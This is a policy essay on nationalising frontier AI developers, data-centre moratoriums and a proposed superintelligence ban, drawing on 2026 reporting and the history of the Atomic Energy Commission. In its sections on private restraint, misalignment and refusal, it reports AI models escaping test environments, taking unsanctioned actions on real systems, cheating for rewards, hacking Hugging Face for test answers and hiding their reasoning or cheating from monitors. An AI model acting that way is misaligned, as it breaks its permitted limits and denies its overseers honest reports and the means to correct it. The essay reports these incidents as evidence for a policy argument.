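| OpenAI waits | Each loses $2 billion | OpenAI loses $20 billion, Anthropic gains $15 billion |
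| OpenAI releases | OpenAI gains $15 billion, Anthropic loses $20 billion | No change |

OpenAI and Anthropic each make more money by releasing their models immediately, whatever the other does. Both therefore release, even if their executives would rather wait. An owner with half of each company would lose only $2 billion in total if both waited. If the delay saved the public $10 billion in expected damage, a public owner would have good reason to choose it.

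The Sanders fund would struggle to arrange a joint delay, because it couldn't order a delay with only half the votes and the bill bars it from coordinating competitors. Congress could add an exception for safety. But it could also get a joint delay without public ownership, because a licensing office that holds every model to the same standard removes much of the reward for rushing.

A common owner might do more good at the less careful companies. In a safety index that Axios reported on, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were far ahead of everyone else. xAI and Meta had frameworks for managing risk but no commitments to safety monitoring. A public owner could require them to adopt the leaders' practices. It could do nothing about the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which published no safety framework.

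### Have private developers held back?

The argument for a common owner is weaker if private developers restrain themselves, as they sometimes did in 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 1 September the company said it would soon release Astra broadly, with the most powerful hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were then trying to reassure both governments and Wall Street.

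Anthropic decided in August that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2, a stronger model, but that its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Withholding Model 2 protected customers from it, but the company was still using it to develop its next systems.

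Other restraint came only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations in the summer after their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies used the time to add monitoring and guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

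In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a more serious problem, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

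The sources were anonymous, and a fear about what executives will do isn't evidence that they have done it. But the sources know the models well, and many presumably own shares that would lose value if the companies slowed down. Their account also fits the year's other evidence. The companies delayed some releases and restricted some abilities, but they kept building more powerful models. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) in September blamed commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors.

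Anthropic warned in June that without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*). Because the warning includes governments, public ownership would not remove that pressure.

### Misalignment under a public owner

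A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A democratically governed laboratory could build one as easily as a private company could, and some people who want nationalisation for safety reasons concede this.

Mills explains why the problem is hard. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Public employees using the same methods would have the same trouble. The main advantage of a public owner is that it could give them more time to find better methods, if it was willing to go without revenue in the meantime.

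### An owner that needs the money

A government that relies on AI dividends has a reason not to delay releases, and the Sanders commission would have another, because its mandate lists financial solvency alongside public safety. Solvency is a less demanding goal than profit, but it can still conflict with safety. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in cash and spends $4 billion a month more than it earns, so its cash will last five months. If its next model needs eight months of testing and nobody will invest until it is ready, the commission has to choose between an early release and a bankruptcy, because it can't use the fund for a rescue.

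The commission's membership would not guarantee that it put safety first. One of the seven seats is for a representative of "public safety or national security interests", and a national security official might well want to speed up AI development. According to the U.S. Senate summary of the bill, one member would have expertise in AI safety, but the bill's text requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a product manager who had left OpenAI two years earlier would qualify.

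States that own other harmful industries often protect them. In China, the same officials run the tobacco regulator and the state cigarette monopoly, which together brought in about 1.6 trillion yuan ($220 billion) in taxes and profits in 2024. China ratified the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005 but still had no comprehensive national smoke-free law twenty years later. In the United States, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke federal environmental laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to punish the public ones.

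A public owner whose purpose is to limit harm can hold back a profitable product. In Sweden, a state company has a monopoly on selling strong alcohol in shops, and it closes on Sundays and offers no discounts. Stockwell and colleagues (2018) estimated that replacing it with private shops would raise alcohol consumption by roughly 20% to 30%. But the company has no domestic rival, and nobody has promised Swedes payments from its profits.

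### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already put one dangerous new technology in public hands. In 1946 Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, the government owned all reactors and plants that produced nuclear material, and the AEC controlled the research results.

The AEC left most of the daily work to contractors. During the war, the army had hired the University of California, DuPont, Union Carbide and others to run government-owned sites, and *The Atomic Energy Commission* records that the AEC kept this system. A nationalised OpenAI could work similarly, with the government owning the models and computers and the existing staff running them under contract.

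Public ownership of nuclear technology didn't slow the arms race. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), hoped to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, but military work took most of the agency's budget for two decades. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the AEC's scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman told the agency to speed up the work.

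Public ownership also didn't keep people safe from the government's own nuclear plants. In December 1949, operators at the Hanford site in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret military experiment, and the public didn't learn of it until 1986. Cleaning up Hanford will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear power stations. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote the new industry, protect the public from it, and continue making weapons. Walker, who was the historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (2000).

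A dispute in 1956 shows what he means. A group of electricity companies wanted to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers said they didn't have enough information to be sure it wouldn't endanger the public. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one, and refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. One of the three said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

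The AEC later moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to developing advanced ones. When small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling systems might fail, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Walker adds that the tests were a poor imitation of a real reactor, and that the AEC's staff took safety seriously. They found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors. Fear of foreign rivals added to the pressure. One commissioner had warned in 1953 that the Soviet Union might win a "nuclear power race".

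In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces today's Department of Energy back to that agency. The NRC (2014) described the split as "separating the regulator from the promoter".

Private companies owned the power stations in these disputes, so the AEC's record after 1954 is stronger evidence against having one agency both promote and regulate an industry than against public ownership. The Sanders commission would have a milder conflict of interest than the AEC because it would not regulate AI. But AI's regulators would still work for a government that relied on the dividends.

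### Who could refuse the government?

A single national project would also remove the companies that can refuse a government's orders, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. In response, the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Critics said the deal left room for surveillance of US citizens, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

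This example supports arguments both for and against public ownership. Competition made Anthropic's refusal much less effective, and a public owner with good principles could have refused on behalf of the whole industry. But the customer was the government itself, and the Sanders commission would be a weak check on it, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets the president dismiss the commission's members at will.

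AI makes this kind of power more dangerous because it reduces the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. A programme to read millions of private messages might once have required thousands of analysts, any of whom could resign or talk to a journalist. With capable AI, a few dozen loyal officials might be enough.

### National, allied and international projects

Researchers have compared several ways for governments to take over frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranked three kinds of project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

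| | Private companies | US national project | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety from accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoiding conflict between states | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoiding misuse by its controllers | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One researcher judges that a national project would be better than private companies at preventing theft and accidents, but worse at preventing misuse and war. Other states might see it as a weapons programme and respond by racing or threatening conflict.

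In the allied partnership, the United States, friendly democracies and the leading companies would share the cost of a huge computing centre and train frontier models there. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contribute more get earlier access. Several governments would have a say, so no single president could easily misuse the models. But Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. The plan also assumes that frontier training will soon cost too much for almost any company, which looked more likely before DeepSeek showed how cheaply a developer could catch up. And allies may hesitate to depend on the United States after the June restrictions on Anthropic's models.

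Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic about a national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in a US national project, and equally high if private companies continue with little regulation. They think a national project would make misuse by terrorists less likely, but war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely. However, they assume the project would race to dominate other countries. A public laboratory that deliberately went slowly would be safer, if rivals believed it was doing so.

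An international owner would avoid some of that suspicion, but the obvious precedent, the Baruch Plan, failed. In 1946 the United States proposed a multinational corporation to develop atomic energy, and the Soviet Union would not support it. Belfield thinks a joint AI project with China is neither feasible nor desirable today.

He suggests an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect AI development without owning it. It would also promote AI research and share the benefits, a combination uncomfortably close to the AEC's double role. Countries that broke the safety rules would lose access to the most advanced chips. Manufacturers might eventually design those chips so that a large training run could start only with every party's approval.

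Some supporters of nationalisation reply that the United States can't credibly promise China a slowdown unless it controls its own developers. It would need the legal power to inspect them and stop their work, but it could have that power without owning them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors regularly visit privately owned chemical plants.

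## Can opposing AI outright work?

Some people on the left doubt that any owner could make frontier AI worth having, so a safer owner wouldn't satisfy them. Their arguments imply that public ownership would change less than its supporters expect, so even people who like AI should consider them.

### The case for refusal

Jacobin's socialist case against nationalising AI argues that skilled workers can bargain for good pay because employers can't get the same knowledge more cheaply elsewhere. Investors are spending billions on AI to create that cheaper source. A translator who earns $60,000 a year has much less to bargain with once software can do most of the job for $600. A half-public OpenAI would sell the same software to the same employer. The article therefore calls for a socialist movement against AI.

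The argument holds for any owner that sells AI to employers. But cheap knowledge also helps the people who have to buy it, such as a tenant who can't afford a lawyer. Who owns the software partly determines whether the translator's lost wages become lower prices, private profits or public revenue. Refusing AI one workplace at a time is also hard, because a union might keep it out of one translation agency only for that agency to lose its customers to another that uses it.

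McQuillan (2022), in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, is more worried about what governments do with AI. He argues that AI helps governments ration services by sorting people into the deserving and undeserving, often without telling people why. One of his examples is NarxCare, an American database that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. It has counted drugs that vets prescribed for people's dogs toward the owners' scores, and doctors have refused painkillers to patients with serious conditions such as endometriosis. Many states force doctors and pharmacists to use databases like this.

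This argument is stronger against state ownership than against private ownership, because the state is often the customer that does the harm. But McQuillan's examples are mostly older scoring systems, and a right to see and challenge the score would help many of those patients. He expects little from such rules and wants workers' councils and people's assemblies to take over the technology rather than switch the computers off. He writes that "we already have all the computing we need," which is an argument against building more data centres.

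The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a con in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They predict that AI won't take people's jobs but will make those jobs worse. Bender bases her case on the theory that a language model can't learn meaning even in principle, because it learns only from the form of text and not from the things the words refer to. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* points out that no improvement in the models could disprove this theory, because it is a claim about what "meaning" is.

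Recent evidence weighs against the claim that AI is a con. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In July, the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Software that can do this is powerful whether or not it understands anything. Bender and Hanna could still be right that investors are paying too much, just as Victorian investors lost fortunes on railways that worked.

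### The data centre moratorium bill

Opponents of AI usually start with data centres because a town can refuse a building much more easily than it can refuse a model. The main bill in Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S.4214, which Sanders proposed with Ocasio-Cortez and then introduced in the Senate on 25 March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres.

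It defines an AI data centre much as Sanders's ownership bill does. The 20-megawatt threshold applies only to sites that count as AI data centres because of their power supply or cooling, so smaller sites that run AI at scale aren't exempt.

The moratorium has no fixed end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and also did the following:

- required federal approval of AI products before release;
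- prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared AI companies' wealth with the public;
- kept new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, gave affected communities the power to reject them, and made sure they created union jobs.

Taken literally, these conditions are almost impossible to meet. Nobody knows how to prevent every job loss, and a data centre that runs on gas will always contribute to climate change. But a later majority in Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time. The bill also sets no fine for building in violation of it, though the Energy Secretary could inspect sites and demand documents.

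The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported in July that the bill had gained little support, partly because members of both parties feared losing American leadership to China. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium.

### What states and cities have done

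Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium. Both chambers passed LD 307, which would have stopped permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support. New York became the first in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing state environmental permits, for up to a year, for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that other governors and state legislators were hesitant to follow her.

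Cities and counties have been much bolder. On 9 June Seattle's council voted unanimously for a one-year halt on accepting applications for data centres above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. Developers had proposed sites with a combined load equal to nearly a third of the city's average. Denver also passed a one-year freeze.

Chang (2026) counted more than 300 local bans and moratoriums between 2023 and June 2026, most of them from 2026 (*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused data centers, according to Scripps News (*Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). In California alone, officials passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and 22 October (CalMatters, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, 2026).

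*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by 4 November voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, 46 of them in favour of tighter controls. Six days after the midterm elections, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, which is not a socialist stronghold, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

### Cancelled, delayed or moved?

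The bans themselves have stopped very little. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to bring online in 2027.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) seems to contradict this. It found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in three months. But the two figures measure different things. A moratorium usually applies to future applications, and *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that many governments now adopt one before any developer has proposed a project. Residents fight existing projects through lawsuits, zoning hearings and pressure on councillors, and only the larger figure includes those fights. It also combines projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed.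 Neither figure includes developers who saw a ban and never applied.

Some projects moved when they met resistance. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that went from Memphis across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water. In Tucson, the city council voted in August 2025 against annexing the site of a huge project. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city, and went ahead there with a cooling system that needed far less water. Developers have also begun suing to overturn refusals, with some early success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

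AI Now cites the Memphis case in arguing for a national moratorium, which would give states and towns time to write their own rules. *Seattle's data center moratorium*, an opinion article in The Seattle Times, starts from the same problem but concludes that moratoriums are pointless, because willing counties will get the buildings and the tax revenue. Its example is Quincy, a small farming town in Washington State with many data centres. The ten largest taxpayers in Quincy's county, seven of them data centres, paid $54 million in 2025.

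Both are right that local bans can push projects elsewhere. By late 2026 these bans had changed where companies built and sometimes how, but had barely reduced how much AI the country could run. A national moratorium would reduce it, so it raises harder questions about China and about who would profit from the shortage.

### The superintelligence ban

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S.5493, which targets AI models rather than buildings. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed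 by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban more than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. Most people in the industry would call a system that only matches humans AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's Astra model might already qualify as AGI, so the bill could ban a model that customers are using today.

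The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate AI research, deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that Sanders and Casar said current models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier developers run now. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. That is consistent with the text, but the bill would still ban current frontier models.

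A ban on superintelligence has to apply before a system is able to overthrow the government, but the bill sets no measurable limit. If a developer's engineers worked 30% faster with a model's help, prosecutors would have to decide whether the model had "greatly" accelerated AI research. People who broke the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years, and their company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A workable bill would specify how to measure the acceleration and how much is illegal.

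Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Several AI company employees endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". In November, Casar said on a podcast that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI) in the next Congress and hoped for some Republican votes. He would first have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions once without defining.

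### Cloning and gene splicing

Human cloning is the best example of a technology that people stopped. It looked feasible after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and dozens of countries banned it. The United States never passed a federal ban, but no one has produced a verified cloned baby there or anywhere else. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, so a clinic would have risked many miscarriages and sick children. There was also little demand for cloning, since few people wanted a clone of themselves and armies had no need for it.

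Gene splicing, which moves DNA between organisms, frightened people just as much in the 1970s. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and extended it while a panel of residents studied the dangers. In February 1977 the council replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The moratorium gave residents a say in those rules but didn't stop the technology. Companies were soon using it to make human insulin, and Cambridge became one of the world's biggest centres of biotechnology.

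AI as a whole is much more like gene splicing than cloning, since customers pay for it and armies want it. Superintelligence resembles cloning in that nobody knows how to make it safe and many people dislike the idea. But a ban on cloning can target a single act, implanting the embryo, whereas developers approach superintelligence through a series of products, each of which sells. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce in one respect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips in a large building, which is much easier to find than a cloning laboratory.

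### Would China catch up?

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Many opponents of a pause likewise argue that China would keep going if America stopped.

How far China could catch up during an American halt depends on what America stops. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the large AI systems it tracked, and China about 15%. If American capacity stayed the same and China's doubled every year, China would need about 2.3 years to close this five-to-one gap. A one-year moratorium on new data centres would therefore leave the United States well ahead in computing, and its developers could keep improving their methods.

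A pause on developing better models is much riskier for the American lead, because Chinese models are only months behind. A year-long pause might erase that lead.

The moratorium bill is also meant to slow AI in other countries. It would prohibit exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. That might hurt China, but it would also hurt Britain and Japan, since hardly any country has laws like the ones Sanders wants.

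Sanders's main answer is a treaty. He points out that Ronald Reagan, a conservative, negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and his September bill would make it US policy to seek an international ban. According to the findings in the moratorium bill, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too. So they disagree with Sanders mainly about whether the United States should stop before China agrees to do the same. Congress could compromise by passing a pause that took effect once China accepted inspections, though China might never accept them.

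### Who gains from scarcity?

Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a data centre moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left", because it would probably concentrate wealth even further. For example, a cloud company might rent out a million AI chips at $2.50 an hour. If a moratorium stopped new supply while demand kept growing, and the price rose to $4, the company would collect an extra $13 billion a year without building anything. Its customers, including start-ups that compete with it, would pay the difference. The Seattle article similarly argues that rich people would buy premium access, while schools and clinics that depend on free tools would get slower service.

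Congress could tax that windfall or control cloud prices during the moratorium, but S.4214 does neither. The bill also has no exemption for public data centres, so it would stop a government from building one for a public rival to ChatGPT. People who want both a moratorium and a public option should ask for that exemption.

### Does opposition cost the left influence?

Transformer's essay argues that the left is losing influence by refusing to take AI seriously. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who said the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. The Nation, The New Republic and other left-leaning magazines have described chatbots as little more than word predictors. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that progress would stall, a few weeks before developers released three much better models. The essay compares this dismissal of AI to the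 way conservatives used to dismiss climate change.

Dismissing AI may also have practical drawbacks. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants found that 44% of Republican consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. This gap can't have mattered much in 2026, since Democrats still won control of Congress. Dean Ball, who used to work on AI policy in the Trump White House, told Transformer that the left should be asking how AI could help governments deliver public services.

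The essay is persuasive about Bender and Hanna's followers, but much less so about people who want to stop AI because they think it could become very powerful. Sanders wants a ban because he thinks superintelligence is possible, and the essay names him as an exception. His opposition has also brought him allies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, campaigns against data centres too, and Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, supports a moratorium in her state.

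Moratoriums can also give their supporters bargaining power, because a developer waiting for permission has a reason to offer lower bills or cleaner power. New York's order directs the state's environmental agency to look for new rules while permits are on hold. Brookings warns that a pause achieves little unless officials use the time to collect data and negotiate.

Campaigners against extreme risks would benefit from more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew a couple of hundred people at most, and recommends an alliance with people who worry about jobs, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would stop campaigning on extreme risks, which ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll. There is evidence for both views. Federal safety approval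 is the first condition in S.4214, so a data centre campaign can include a demand about dangerous models. But residents mostly complain about electricity, water and noise, and resolving those complaints would not stop a dangerous model.

### What the public wants

Supporters of restrictions often say that the public agrees with them. Kampf-Lassin collected several polls from 2026 in *It's Time to Topple the AI Oligarchy* (2026), Cappelletti reported another, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025:

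| Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI data centres in the respondent's area | More than 70% opposed |
| AP-NORC and University of Chicago | AI's environmental impact | 53% "extremely" or "very" concerned, up from 41% in 2025 |
| Athena Insights | AI's impacts | Nearly three times as many concerned as excited |
| Verasight | Taking wealth back from AI companies, in line with Sanders's plan | More than two-thirds in favour |
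| Future of Life Institute | Superhuman AI | 64% against developing it until it is proven safe, or ever |

The Verasight result is the most relevant to public ownership, but Kampf-Lassin doesn't give the exact question or the sample size. The wording could change the answer a lot. A question that mentioned $1,000 a year would probably get more support than one that mentioned directors chosen by a commission of political appointees.

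The Gallup result is strong evidence about where people want data centres, but not about whether they want AI. People can oppose a data centre nearby and still want AI, just as many who would fight an airport near their home still fly. The polls suggest that voters see no conflict between restricting AI companies and taking a share of their wealth.

### Owning what you want to ban

Sanders sees no conflict either. He sponsored the moratorium, the ownership fund and the superintelligence ban in the same year. Kampf-Lassin also supports both approaches. He wants to block data centres while billionaires control AI, and to put the technology to public use later.

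The three bills can work together. The ownership fund could meet the moratorium's condition on sharing AI companies' wealth, and the new department could meet its condition on approval before release. A government can own half of a company and forbid it to make one product without contradiction, just as it can own a chemicals company and ban chemical weapons.

The conflict is about money, because the fund's starting value of $7 trillion reflects investors' hopes for much more capable AI. If a permanent ban on superintelligence cut the companies' value by 40%, the fund would be worth $4.2 trillion, and the possible annual payment would fall from about $1,030 a person to about $620. A company that broke the ban could also face the corporate death penalty, which would destroy the government's own shares.

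The order of the bills would therefore matter. If the fund came first, millions of people would have a payment to lose when Congress debated the ban. If the ban came first, share prices would already reflect it when the fund received its half of the shares, and nobody would be giving up money they expected. The moratorium is harder to combine with the fund. A fund created during the moratorium would own half of companies whose value might jump when it ended, so the public would have a financial reason to end it early.
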